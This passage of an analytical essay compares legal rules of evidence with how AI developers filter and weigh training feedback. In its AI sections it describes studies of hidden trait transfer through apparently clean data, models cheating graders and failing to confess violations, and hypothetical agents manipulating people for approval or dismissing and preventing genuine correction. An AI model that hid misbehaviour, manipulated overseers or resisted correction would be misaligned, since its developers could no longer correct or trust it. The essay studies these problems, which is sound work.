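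Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. They found it when they used LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on to the student, but not when they trained all of the student's parameters. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, compared with 8.9% for the original model. Without standing instructions, the student named wolves in 12.9% of its answers. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer after training all the parameters of a small Pythia model, so the dispute is mostly about how robust the effect is.

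Tang and colleagues also tested which feature of the lists transmits the preference. They counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's lists. Then they took lists from an unbiased model and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. The new lists shared only these frequencies with the teacher's lists, yet they preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A filter that checks one list at a time would not flag any of them. To detect the bias, it would have to compare the whole collection with numbers from an unbiased model.

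Another of their experiments is closer to feedback than the number lists, which are training examples. The student wrote ordinary text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The researchers had screened the text for the animal and related words, but a liking for bears still passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. When they also removed animal names from the probabilities in a related experiment, the effect shrank sharply but didn't always disappear.

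*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the result to models that handle images. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats it as one of several ways a student model can pick up a bias from data that looks clean to both human readers and AI judges. Most of the traits in these experiments are trivial, such as a favourite animal, tree or colour, but the findings still give developers a reason to ask who produced their data as well as what it contains.

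### Asking the model to confess

Developers can also ask a model directly whether it did anything wrong. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* (Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a "confession" after each answer. According to Quartz, the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, says whether it followed each one, and admits to things like inventing facts or exploiting a weak grader. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer.

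Suppose cheating on a task earns 10, an honest attempt earns 6, and an honest confession earns 1. A model that cheats and admits it gets 11, and one that cheats and denies it gets 10. If the model lost the 10 by confessing, it would score higher by denying that it cheated. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the researchers compare letting the model keep the 10 to an "anonymous tip line" where it can turn itself in and keep its reward. Cheating still earns as much as it did before, so the method helps developers find misbehaviour but does not discourage it.

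Courts sometimes trust an admission for the opposite reason, that it could harm the speaker. The hearsay exception for statements against interest is based on the assumption that people rarely say damaging things about themselves unless those things are true. OpenAI removed the penalty for confessing, so a confession no longer has that guarantee, and its reliability depends on whether the reward model can distinguish true confessions from false ones.

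*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that, in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a model trained to confess did so much more often than the ordinary model. According to Quartz, OpenAI said the trained model failed to confess about 4.4% of the time when it broke the rules. If the 4.4% were instead a share of all the tests, and the model broke the rules in a fifth of them, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

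Some false confessions are also likely. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned models about bad habits they had not been trained to have. One Llama model falsely confessed to four of these habits in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. None of them was OpenAI's confession model, so the result shows only that false confessions happen and that their rate varies greatly between models.

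A model also can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models said they would do in various situations with what they did. The correlation was only 0.04, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. OpenAI's model has an easier task, because it reports on an answer it has just written and can reread. Some evidence also suggests that honesty learned on easy questions carries over to harder ones. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which models that had learned to admit factual mistakes also admitted to hidden goals.

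The most serious difficulty arises if developers use the confessions as feedback. Penalising the behaviour that a model confesses to once again discourages confession. The Center for AI Safety points out that such training would favour honest models that behave well, but also dishonest ones that misbehave and don't confess. It is therefore safest to use confessions to find faults in the training, which developers can then fix without penalising the model for confessing.

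### Written rankings of sources

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that rank how much authority their models should give to different sources. OpenAI's Model Spec, as it stood in late 2025, puts OpenAI's fundamental rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users. Text from web pages or tools has no authority by default. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 generally gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to businesses that build on its Claude models, then to users, though this order is not strict. Under the constitution, Claude should treat instructions inside a document or search result as information, not as commands.

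These rankings settle whose instructions a model should follow, not whose reports are accurate. A user who asks for help with a printer ranks below OpenAI in the Model Spec, but knows much better than OpenAI whether the printer now works. The constitution comes closer to a rule of evidence when it suggests that Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool more than a low-quality website. But that advice concerns what Claude reads while it works, not the ratings used to train it.

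OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution influence training indirectly. OpenAI considers whether answers fit the Model Spec when it chooses reward signals, and Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to rank possible responses for training data. They affect what a grader rewards, but they don't determine how much a user's thumbs-up should count against the grader's rating. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when OpenAI added a reward signal that probably encouraged it.

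## Who may change the rules, and how quickly does it happen?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. Courts, by contrast, have often kept a rule of evidence for decades after judges and scholars explained what was wrong with it, partly because people disagreed about who had the authority to change it.

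England's highest court split on that question in *Myers v DPP* (1964). Myers bought wrecked cars, stole similar ones and sold the stolen cars as repaired wrecks. He could swap the number plates, but not the number cast into each engine block, which the manufacturer had recorded when it built the car. Nobody could identify the workers who had recorded each number, so the records were hearsay, and no exception covered them. Three of the five judges excluded the records, although there was little reason to doubt their accuracy. Lord Reid, in the majority, thought parts of hearsay law absurd, but he wanted Parliament to reform the whole of it rather than have judges "make do and mend".

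England therefore waited for Parliament to change the law. Canada's judges preferred the view of the two dissenters and changed the law themselves, while the United States gave most of the work to committees.

### Canada's judges replace a list with two principles

In *Ares v. Venner* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada admitted nurses' notes in a malpractice case because the notes were needed and there was good reason to trust them. Other courts rarely applied that reasoning more broadly for the next twenty years, until a case arose in which the listed hearsay exceptions were plainly inadequate.

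In *R. v. Khan* (1990), a girl of three and a half told her mother, minutes after they left a doctor's office, that the doctor had sexually abused her. The trial judge found the girl unable to testify and excluded her statement to her mother, which ended the prosecution. An appeal court tried to fit her words into the Canadian version of the exception for excited utterances. But as Paciocco points out in *The Hearsay Exceptions*, the girl was calm because she was too innocent to be startled by what the doctor had done. Justice McLachlin wrote that using the exception here would "deform it beyond recognition".

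The Supreme Court instead held that a judge may admit hearsay that fits no exception if it is necessary and reliable. The girl's statement was necessary because she couldn't testify. It was reliable because a child that young had no reason to invent the story, and a stain on her clothing supported her account.

This let courts hear good evidence that the list had kept out, but lawyers could no longer tell from the list alone what a judge would admit. One critic wrote in 1993 that a test of necessity and reliability was "just too vague to be of any practical use". In 2000 the Supreme Court answered part of this complaint in *R. v. Starr*. York University's *From Khan to Khelawon* (2007) explains that the Court kept the old exceptions to preserve predictability, efficiency and guidance. But it made them subject to the two principles, so in rare cases a judge could exclude a statement that fitted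 an exception. Paciocco compares the result to rock, paper, scissors, with "principles bashing rules, discretion covering principles, and rules cutting discretion". He thought it worthwhile, given what is at stake in a trial.

*Starr* also wrongly barred judges from considering any other evidence that supported or contradicted a statement when deciding whether to admit it. Under that rule, a judge could not have considered the stain in *Khan*.

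The Supreme Court of Canada corrected this six years later in *R. v. Khelawon* (2006), a case about a retirement home. A cook found a resident badly injured in his room, with his belongings packed in garbage bags. The resident said that the manager, Ramnarine Khelawon, had beaten him and threatened to kill him. He repeated this to the police on video but died before the trial. The Court told judges to consider supporting and conflicting evidence where appropriate, and unanimously excluded the video. The resident's injuries could have come from a fall, his medical records described him as paranoid, and the cook who took him to the police had earlier lost her job under Khelawon. The Court added that prosecutors could have had the resident questioned before he died, with the defence present.

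The lower-court judges had argued over whether an "exception" from an earlier case covered the video. The Supreme Court warned that its own decisions were turning into a new list, which would be only "(for the time being) less ossified" than the old one.

### How much support is enough?

Once judges could consider supporting evidence, they needed to know how much was enough. In *R. v. Bradshaw* (2017), a man named Thielen had told an undercover officer that he had killed one of two murder victims and that Robert Bradshaw had killed the other. Later, he re-enacted the murders on video for the police and implicated Bradshaw in both. He pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and refused to testify at Bradshaw's trial, so the prosecution played the video.

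Forensic evidence matched Thielen's description of the killings, and he described the weather correctly. But as York University's *Catch & Release* (2017) explains, none of this implicated Bradshaw. Thielen would have known how the victims died and what the weather was like whether or not Bradshaw was there, so getting those details right was almost no evidence that he was telling the truth about Bradshaw.

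The majority ruled that supporting evidence can establish a statement's reliability only if it shows that the "only likely explanation" for the statement is that it is true or accurate on the important points. Justice Moldaver, dissenting, called this "a threshold test within a threshold test" and feared it would keep valuable evidence from juries. The majority had the better argument about Thielen's video, since the prosecution was using proof that he knew about the murders to show that he was honest about his partner. Moldaver's complaint about complexity is harder to answer, because by 2017 a Canadian judge had to consider the old exceptions, the two principles, two ways of showing reliability and a special test for supporting evidence.

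In *Realizing the Potential of the Principled Approach to Evidence* (2013), Dufraimont concluded that the reform almost completely removed the old law's rigidity but made hearsay law more complex. She attributes the complexity to the courts' decision to add principles on top of the hearsay rules, rather than replace the rules as they did in some other areas of evidence. Judges have also disagreed despite detailed guidance. Law360 Canada's *Split SCC quashes convictions, orders new trial in judgment on hearsay* describes a later case in which all seven judges applied the *Bradshaw* test but disagreed about the result.

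Other critics think the Court chose its principles badly. Moen, in *Seeking More Than Truth*, observes that the Court has explained reliability at length but necessity hardly at all. Coughlan, in *The Principled Exception and the Forgotten Criterion*, argues that judges neglect a third requirement, that admitting hearsay must not undermine another rule of evidence. Without it, a prosecutor could use a wife's statement to the police to get around a law that stops her from testifying against her husband. Koch, in *The Hearsay Rule's True Raison d'Etre*, objects that the Court took its approach from Wigmore, whose history of the hearsay rule he thinks is wrong. If he is right, the Court's new approach, like its old one, rests on an untested theory.

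### Parliament rewrites English law

Parliament dealt with the problem in *Myers* within about a year by admitting business records in criminal trials. Wider reform took much longer. A 1968 Act loosened the hearsay rule in civil cases, but the Law Commission reported in 1993 that such reforms had been too cautious and their procedures too cumbersome. The Civil Evidence Act 1995 then barred courts from excluding civil evidence "on the ground that it is hearsay".

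Under the 1995 Act, judges in civil cases no longer exclude evidence because it is hearsay, but decide how much weight to give it. They consider, among other things, whether the party could reasonably have brought the original speaker to court, how soon after the event the speaker made the statement, and whether anyone involved had a motive to mislead. Parties must normally give notice that they plan to use hearsay. Lawyers no longer have to argue about dozens of exceptions, but they can't be sure before the trial how much a second-hand statement will count. The change was easier to make in England than it would have been in America, because English judges decide nearly all civil cases without a jury.

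Criminal trials were more difficult. In *Sparks v R*, a case from Bermuda, a court tried a white American airman for indecently assaulting a girl who was not quite four. She had told her mother that her attacker was a "coloured boy", but she didn't testify, and the jury could not hear what she had said. The same rule that ended the prosecution in *Khan* kept out evidence that the accused was innocent.

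The Criminal Justice Act 2003, which took effect in April 2005, kept the general ban on hearsay but widened the exceptions. Courts may admit statements from witnesses who are dead, ill, abroad, missing or afraid to testify, with extra safeguards in cases of fear. A party can't rely on these exceptions if it caused the witness's absence to prevent them from testifying. The Act also added a "safety valve" that lets a judge admit any hearsay in the interests of justice. The judge must consider nine factors, including the statement's importance, the speaker's apparent reliability and how hard it would be to challenge the statement.

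The safety valve would have helped the airman, but one could object, as Justice Scalia did to the *Roberts* test in America, that judges can use a long list of factors to justify almost anything. The objection is weaker in England because the Act also requires a judge to stop a case that depends on hearsay too unconvincing to support a safe conviction.

Another challenge came from the European Court of Human Rights, which had held that a trial was unfair if the conviction rested solely or decisively on a witness the accused never had a chance to question. English judges replied that an absolute rule would give defendants a licence to intimidate witnesses. In 2009 the UK Supreme Court declined to follow the European court on this point, and in 2011 the European court softened its position, asking instead whether the trial had enough other safeguards. Each court could consider the other's criticism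 without first accepting the other's rule.

### American committees amend a sentence at a time

In the United States, a federal rule of evidence normally changes in these steps:

1. An advisory committee of judges, lawyers and scholars drafts an amendment.
2. A second committee, which oversees all the federal procedural rules, approves it for publication.
3. The public has about six months to comment.
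4. The advisory committee revises the draft, and the second committee and a national conference of judges approve it.
5. The Supreme Court adopts it by May 1 and sends it to Congress.
6. It takes effect on December 1 unless Congress intervenes.

Rule 807, the catch-all exception for hearsay, is one result of this process. It owes much to *Dallas County v. Commercial Union Assurance Co.* (1961), a case about a courthouse in Selma, Alabama, whose clock tower collapsed in 1957. The county blamed lightning, which its insurance covered, and pointed to charred timbers in the wreckage. The insurers found a 1901 local newspaper article describing a fire in the building during its construction. No hearsay exception clearly covered the article, but an appeals court admitted it because nobody else was likely to remember the fire and a small-town reporter would probably not have made one up about the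 new courthouse.

When Congress considered the Federal Rules in the 1970s, the House of Representatives deleted the catch-all hearsay exception because it thought the exception would make the law too uncertain. The Senate restored it but said courts should use it "very rarely, and only in exceptional circumstances". Congress required hearsay admitted under the exception to have guarantees of trustworthiness "equivalent" to those of the listed exceptions.

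That comparison was hard to make because the guarantees behind a dying declaration and a business record have little in common, and forfeiture by wrongdoing has nothing to do with reliability. In his 2014 opinion, Judge Posner wanted the catch-all exception to replace much of the rest of hearsay law. Many practising lawyers opposed giving judges so much discretion, because they need to predict what evidence a court will hear before they can advise a client to settle.

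The committee chose a much smaller change. Since December 2019, Rule 807 has required a statement to have "sufficient" guarantees of trustworthiness. Judges no longer have to make an impossible comparison, but they have no benchmark for what is "sufficient". The statement must still be better evidence on the point than anything else the party can reasonably get. The amendment also requires judges to consider any evidence that supports the statement, settling a disagreement among American courts over whether such evidence counts. Two years earlier, in *Bradshaw*, Canada's Supreme Court had restricted the use of supporting evidence.

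The committee has been just as cautious with more recent drafts. Furman reported in December 2025 that it was holding back its deepfake rule because it wasn't yet convinced that courts needed one. It had also rejected two professors' proposal to give judges open-ended discretion over suspected fakes because it feared inconsistent results. A proposed change to the rule on using a defendant's old convictions would add the word "substantially" to a balancing test that many courts had misapplied. Another would make the start of the trial the end point of a ten-year time limit, partly because that date would be hard for the parties to manipulate.

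### How long did correction take?

| Rule | Strong criticism | Change | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on interested witnesses and parties, England | 1827 | 1843 to 1898 | 16 to 71 |
| Hearsay in criminal trials, England | 1964 | 2003 | 39 |
| Reliance on listed hearsay exceptions, Canada | 1970 | 1990 | 20 |
| Test for eyewitness identifications, New Jersey | 1977 | 2011 | 34 |
| Catch-all hearsay exception, US federal courts | 2014 | 2019 | 5 |
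| Excited utterances, US federal courts | 1928 | None by 2026 | 98 so far |

Each delay is counted from when a prominent critic objected to the rule. Most of these rules had earlier critics, so the true delays are probably longer. The shortest delay preceded a small amendment that left the rest of hearsay law unchanged.

Delay can be useful. The public comments on Rule 707 exposed problems in the draft before any court had to apply it, whereas the mistake in *Starr* bound Canadian judges from the day of the decision. But every year of delay adds cases decided under the old rule, and courts can't reopen most of them.

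Developers can act much faster once they notice a problem. They can also keep an earlier model and go back to it, as OpenAI did, while no court can undo the effects of a bad rule on everyone convicted under it.

### Can a rule block its own correction?

A rule of evidence limits what a jury hears, but not what judges or legislators may read when they decide whether to keep the rule. The New Jersey court could study psychology experiments that no jury in the case had heard about. This safeguard against bad rules has sometimes failed. In California in the 1850s, courts refused to hear Chinese residents as witnesses, and those residents could not vote either, so they had little influence on the legislature that could have lifted the ban.

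A developer whose filter is a separate program is in a position similar to a legislature's. Cursor could change how it treated Composer's broken tool calls without involving Composer. Difficulties arise when an agent applies the rule itself and can also affect what its developers do.

Suppose an agent has learned to ignore feedback from anyone who has been deceived, and wrongly concludes that its developers were deceived by a false log. When they tell it that the log is accurate, it ignores them because it thinks they are deceived. They then tell it that its test for deception is faulty, and it ignores that for the same reason.

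An online proposal for "complete feedback" is meant to keep every part of a system open to correction. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers can only reward or punish what an agent does. The agent might hypothesize that good work is good, or that whatever gets rewarded is good. The second hypothesis is consistent with any sequence of rewards, so developers can't rule it out by punishing the agent for tampering. Under that hypothesis, tampering is bad only when it leads to punishment.

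The proposal uses logical induction, a mathematical model of reasoning that works like a betting market. Simple programs called traders bet on whether statements are true, and those that bet well gain influence. The market's prices represent the system's beliefs. With complete feedback, the developers could add any trader they liked, including one that removes a bad hypothesis's influence by working out its bets and taking the other side.

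The system would accept all the feedback it had already received, but it would not have to trust feedback it expected in the future. If it trusted all future feedback, it could make any plan count as good by manipulating people into approving it later. Developers would therefore train it to distrust feedback that it could get only by manipulation. But that again gives the system a rule of admissibility, and a reason to alter itself so that it ignores feedback it considers corrupt. If it is wrong about what is corrupt, its developers can no longer use feedback to correct it. The proposal leaves open whether any design can prevent the system both from manipulating people and from dismissing genuine correction.

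Changing how suspicious the system is doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it gives each correction a suspicion score and ignores those above a cutoff.

| Cutoff | Genuine corrections ignored, out of 100 | Manipulated corrections accepted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 | 40 | 5 |

Lowering the cutoff makes manipulation less useful but loses the developers another 30 genuine corrections, and raising it again reverses both effects. A more accurate score would let through less manipulation and discard fewer genuine corrections, but a system that gains from approval would look for kinds of manipulation that score low.

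One commenter asked for the mathematics behind the proposal, including how adding a trader amounts to giving feedback, and the proposer agreed that the idea needed a fuller account. Another objected that logical induction describes beliefs, while accepting correction depends on a system's goals, so being able to make an AI believe that the sky is green is an odd example of control over it. The proposer replied that predictions can affect the world. If people trust a forecast enough to follow it, their actions can make it come true, so even a system that only predicts needs correcting.

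The second commenter also doubted that corrections would last. If training keeps pushing a system towards accurate beliefs and developers insert an inaccurate one, training may undo the change. The commenter saw no such conflict where several predictions would each come true if the system made them. For example, a system could expect to stand up and then do so, or expect to stay seated and do that, and be right either way. Accuracy doesn't favour either prediction, so feedback can determine which one the system makes. This objection limits what developers could correct by inserting beliefs, but the dilemma still arises for any system that judges its own feedback.

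The same commenter suggested an agent that judges each plan by applying its present standards to the predicted outcome, not by expected reward. Such an agent gains nothing by seizing its reward signal or talking people into approval, because neither improves the outcome by its present standards. But a correction that changed those standards would usually lead to outcomes the agent now judges worse, so it would have a reason to prevent the correction.

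## Is it better to exclude doubtful evidence or to weigh it?

An agent that ignores every correction above a suspicion cutoff will ignore some genuine ones. It could instead consider all of them and give the suspicious ones less weight. Legal writers have argued about a similar choice in court since Bentham, who wanted courts to hear nearly everything. They call the system he favoured free proof, in which the fact-finder hears all relevant evidence and weighs it without fixed rules.

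### Bentham's case for hearing everything

Twining (2019) points out in *Bentham's Theory of Evidence* that people draw inferences from evidence all day and almost never follow formal rules about what they may consider, an approach known as free proof. *Less Evidence, Better Knowledge* (2015) sets out the Benthamite argument that when people do disregard information, they first judge what it is worth. A court with an exclusionary rule instead rejects a whole category of witnesses in advance, so it loses the honest ones along with the liars.

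Bentham, in *The Works, Volume VI*, calls exclusion "a False Security against Deception" and prefers "Cautionary Instructions" to "unbending Rules". The law would advise judges on how a financial interest tends to affect testimony, and the judge would decide how far it had affected a particular witness, instead of barring that witness from testifying. Bentham also proposed that a party offering suspicious evidence declare that he believed it, and that the court record the cases in which it had received such evidence. Somebody could later study those cases, which would be impossible if the court had refused to hear the witnesses.

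Bentham accepted exclusion in some cases to avoid delay, expense or "vexation", the trouble that giving evidence causes people. He would have kept a Catholic's confession to a priest out of court, but would have made lawyers reveal what their clients had told them.

A mathematical argument also supports his view. Someone who reasons perfectly can't expect to decide worse after hearing one more piece of evidence, if hearing it takes no time, money or effort, because they can always give it no weight.

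The law has mostly moved toward weighing doubtful evidence, as Bentham wanted, though he deserves only part of the credit. French revolutionaries stopped counting proofs in 1791, long before his *Rationale* appeared, and told jurors to follow their inner conviction. Much of continental Europe later adopted free proof as well. In England, according to Twining, reformers who used Bentham's arguments rarely named him, and proposals generally needed the legal profession's support to succeed. Even Wigmore, who wanted to keep some exclusionary rules, recommended that a new American code of evidence guide judges without binding them.

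Twining worries that fixed rankings are coming back through software. His doctor once brought up an algorithm that ranked types of medical evidence, with repeated randomised trials at the top and expert opinion near the bottom. The algorithm reminded Twining of Gilbert's ranking of documents above witnesses, which Bentham had attacked. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctor, because researchers can check how often each type of medical study turns out to be wrong, and Gilbert had no such evidence for his ranking.

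### One witness out of ten

Free proof works well only if the fact-finder can tell what each piece of evidence is worth, and this depends partly on how the evidence reached the court.

Suppose a witness supports 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Testimony for a claim then multiplies the odds that it is true by 4, so if the odds were even before, the probability rises to 80%.

Suppose a party secretly questions ten such witnesses, whose mistakes are independent, and presents one who supports its claim. If the claim is true, the party will almost certainly find a supporter. If the claim is false, the chance that all ten say so is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the party will find a supporter about 89% of the time. The testimony therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1/0.89, or about 1.12.

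| Witnesses the party questioned | Chance of finding a supporter for a false claim | What the testimony multiplies the odds by | Probability of the claim, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.67 | 73% |
| 5 | 67% | 1.49 | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.12 | 53% |
| 20 | 99% | 1.01 | 50% |

The witness in court may be equally sincere in every row, so cross-examination about what the witness saw would not reveal the difference. A fact-finder who knows nothing about the other nine will put the probability at 80% when it should be 53%. Excluding the witness would have left the fact-finder at 50%, which is much closer. Weighing the testimony correctly would be better still, but the fact-finder would need to know how many witnesses the party chose from, which the party has every reason to hide.

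It also requires knowing how the party chose its witnesses, because the same testimony could be good evidence for the claim or overwhelming evidence against it. Suppose the court learns that the party questioned ten witnesses and would have called every one who supported the claim. If the party calls only one, the other nine contradicted the claim, and the odds that it is true fall by a factor of 4⁸, or about 65,000.

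The same arithmetic applies to an automatic checker that passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A model that makes ten independent wrong attempts at a problem has an 89% chance of getting at least one past the checker. A developer who sees only the attempt that passed will greatly overestimate how strongly the pass indicates a right answer.

### Excluding evidence to get better evidence

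Nance (1991) starts from the same problem in *Missing Evidence*. The parties gather the evidence in a common-law trial, and each has a strong incentive to present only what helps its case. An opponent might track down the other nine witnesses, but Nance doubts that competition between the parties always makes up for this filtering. Sometimes neither side looks for a piece of evidence, or both know about it and neither thinks it would help.

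Nance argues that many exclusionary rules exist to bring more information into court. In *Best Evidence Principle* (1988), he had already defended the underlying principle that a party should present the best evidence reasonably available. For example, a court will not let a party testify from memory about what a letter said unless the party produces the letter or has a good excuse, such as a fire that destroyed it. Someone's memory of the letter is better than no evidence, but the court refuses it because it expects the party to get the letter. Nance explains the hearsay rule similarly, since excluding a second-hand account gives the party a reason to bring the original speaker.

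Nance's argument is a good answer to Bentham's point that exclusion discards information. Bentham takes the available evidence as given and asks whether the court should hear it, whereas Nance asks what evidence the parties will bring if they know the rule.

The answer depends on how often parties respond to exclusion by producing better evidence. Suppose a court decides correctly 90% of the time with the original evidence, 70% with a second-hand version and 50% with neither. Excluding all second-hand evidence is then better than admitting it if parties produce the original more than half the time. But exclusion can't produce anything better when the best evidence available is a dead man's remark. The rule is much safer if it excuses parties who can't produce the original, because the court then falls to 50% only when a party could have produced it and didn't.

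Nance's principle suggests that the court in the ten-witness example should refuse to hear the chosen witness until the party lists everyone it questioned. The court can then weigh the testimony properly.

### Rules for judges who make mistakes

Bentham's followers often accept that a judge may reject a particular piece of evidence as unreliable, but object to rejecting an entire category. Schauer (2008), in *In Defense of Rule-Based Evidence Law*, defends exclusion by category and compares it with rule-consequentialism, the moral theory that people should follow the rules that have the best results overall, even when breaking one might do more good in a particular case. A person who decides each case separately will sometimes see an exception where there isn't one. A rule is worth having if those mistakes would do more harm than the rule does.

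Weighing doubtful evidence can do less harm than excluding it, even when weighing leads to more mistakes. Suppose that 70 of every 100 statements of a certain kind would mislead the court and 30 would help it. A court that excludes them all treats 70 correctly. A judge who examines each statement and classifies it correctly 65% of the time treats only 65 correctly. But suppose that admitting a misleading statement does one unit of harm and losing a helpful one does three. The court that excludes everything loses 30 helpful statements, for a total harm of 90. The judge, on average, loses 10.5 helpful statements and admits 24.5 misleading ones, for a total harm of 56.

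Schauer's argument therefore supports having some rules, but it doesn't show that any existing rule is good. Showing that would require measuring how often judges are wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. The experiments in which judges missed flaws planted in a study, or could not disregard inadmissible information, suggest that Schauer is right to worry. But according to *On the Supposed Expertise of Judges in Evaluating Evidence*, a response to his work, research on how judges reason is sparse, and research comparing them with jurors is even sparser.

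Excluding evidence can help even if the fact-finder makes no mistakes in reasoning. *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Lester, Persico and Visschers, 2012) models a juror who reasons correctly but finds it tiring to work through difficult evidence.

In their example, a juror has to decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles per hour, when any speed from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The juror loses 100 points for a wrong verdict, and also loses points for the effort of understanding evidence. One piece of evidence reveals whether the speed was between 0 and 20, and understanding it takes 5 points. The other reveals whether the speed was between 10 and 50, and understanding it takes 35.

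| Evidence the juror works through | Chance of a wrong verdict | Juror's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50 |
| Easy only | 30% | 35 |
| Hard only | 10% | 45 |
| Both | 0% | 40 |

The juror prefers to look only at the easy evidence and is wrong 30% of the time. If the judge excludes that evidence, the juror does best to work through the hard evidence, and the chance of a wrong verdict falls to 10%.

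However, excluding the easy evidence helps only if the hard evidence would take the juror between 30 and 40 units of effort. Below 30, the juror would look at both pieces anyway, and exclusion would make the verdict worse. Above 40, exclusion would leave the juror guessing. Lester and colleagues conclude that a fixed exclusionary rule is unlikely to be best, because the right decision depends on all the other evidence in the case. They prefer to give the judge broad discretion, so their model supports exclusion but not Schauer's use of fixed rules. The model also assumes that the judge knows how hard the juror will find each piece of evidence.

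An argument by Sanchirico favours a fixed rule. Courts generally exclude evidence of a defendant's bad character. If they admitted it, a man with a bad reputation might expect to be convicted whatever he did, and would have less reason to obey the law. Excluding his reputation makes the verdict depend more on things he can control. This gives him a reason to obey the law only if he can predict what the court will exclude, so leaving the decision to a judge's discretion in each case would not work.

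### Who should bear the mistakes?

The argument so far has been about how many decisions a court gets right. The legal scholar Alex Stein thinks evidence law also has to decide who should bear the risk of a wrong decision. The review essay *Allocating the Risk of Error* (2007) discusses his book on the subject, *Foundations of Evidence Law*.

A supporter of free proof could reply that the standard of proof already does this. *The Pursuit of Truth and the Justification in Legal Fact-Finding* (Lee, 2025) compares Bentham's work with that of the philosopher Larry Laudan, who sets that standard with a formula. If convicting an innocent person is n times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + 1/n). For n = 10, the threshold is about 91%. Once society has chosen the threshold, Laudan wants the rest of the system to seek the truth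 without favouring either side.

The formula controls the balance between the two kinds of mistake, but not which innocent people suffer from them. Suppose 1,000 people attended a concert, 950 of them climbed the fence without paying, and nobody kept a record of who bought a ticket. Each person is 95% likely to be guilty. A court that looked only at the threshold would convict all 1,000, including the 50 who paid, whose own conduct would make no difference to the verdict. Stein would not let a court rely on evidence that nobody can test against the facts of the individual's case. If there were no other evidence, his rule would let 950 guilty people go, which Laudan could fairly call a serious drawback.

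A developer who discards a group's ratings to improve overall accuracy makes a similar choice about who will bear the remaining mistakes.

### Does exclusion need a jury?

Damaška thinks the dispute depends a good deal on how a court works. In *Evidence Law Adrift* (1997), which Lee discusses, he connects common-law evidence rules with two features of the trial, among others. The court is divided between a judge and a jury, so the judge can examine evidence and keep it from the people who will decide the case. The parties also control which evidence the court receives, so the court may need protection from their choices.

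A continental judge usually both gathers the evidence and decides the facts. Continental lawyers know the dangers of hearsay, but according to Damaška their systems seldom exclude it. When a judge does exclude evidence, perhaps because the police obtained it illegally, the judge has already seen it. The written judgment must justify the verdict as if the judge had not seen it, and nobody can check whether the excluded evidence influenced how the judge read the rest of the evidence. Lee takes this as a reason to pay less attention to what courts admit and more to how they justify their conclusions.

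If Damaška is right, abolishing juries would remove part of the case for exclusion, but judges who depend on the parties for evidence would still have Nance's reason to exclude some of it. English civil courts are fairly consistent with this, since they now admit hearsay but still ask whether the party could have called the original speaker as a witness.

Training has both features that Damaška identifies. The boat in the racing game chose where to go and therefore which rewards it received, much as a party chooses its witnesses. A developer can also filter ratings before training, which separates screening from deciding more completely than any court can. However, filtering did not stop the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained from becoming harmful.

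### Should an AI system learn how to interpret feedback?

AI researchers have had a similar argument. In *Learning Normativity*, Abram Demski proposes that a system should treat no feedback as beyond doubt, and should learn how to interpret it instead of relying on a method its designers fixed in advance. Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman reviewed the proposal in 2021.

Demski's main example is a child learning a language. The adults around the child make mistakes, and nobody can state all the rules of grammar, yet the child learns to speak correctly and can eventually spot the adults' mistakes. The reviewers object that language has no single correct usage, since a journalist and a novelist follow different norms. Their objection weakens the example, but people still learn a language from imperfect speakers without a list of which sentences to trust.

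The proposal resembles free proof because it excludes no category of feedback at the start. But Bentham relied on the common sense of judges to weigh evidence, while an AI system has to acquire something like that common sense in training.

Suppose a user tells a system that "some of the tests passed". This is literally true even if all of them passed, but a person would infer that some failed, because otherwise the user would have said "all". With the right feedback, a system might learn to make the same inference and then reinterpret what earlier users had told it.

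But the system also has to interpret feedback about how to interpret feedback. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski considers adding a second level of hypotheses to evaluate the ordinary ones. People could then correct the ordinary hypotheses but not the ones evaluating them. He would rather have one system in which hypotheses evaluate one another and themselves, an aim that the "complete feedback" proposal shares. He admits it is unclear how such a system should learn. If it loses trust in one hypothesis, it should also discount that hypothesis's evaluations of the others, which changes how far it trusts them, and so on.

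Demski's first attempt used quantilisers, like the randomising agents that Everitt and colleagues tested. A quantiliser needs a way of scoring options, a reasonably safe set of options to draw from, and a number that sets how selective to be. Demski had other quantilisers choose all three, and still others choose the inputs to those, until another round would change nothing. By his own account this did not fully work. The system still depended on a fixed rule for turning feedback into changes in the system.

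The reviewers add that a system that examines itself will depend heavily on its starting assumptions, and that two such systems might reach different conclusions about feedback. The no-free-lunch theorem supports this view. Learning to interpret feedback can reduce how much designers have to specify, but they will still have to specify something.

### Is a fixed method good enough?

One reply to *Learning Normativity* was that a fixed method might interpret feedback well enough to produce good results, even if it missed some of what people meant. A system with a decent idea of what it means to be helpful may not need to learn at every level.

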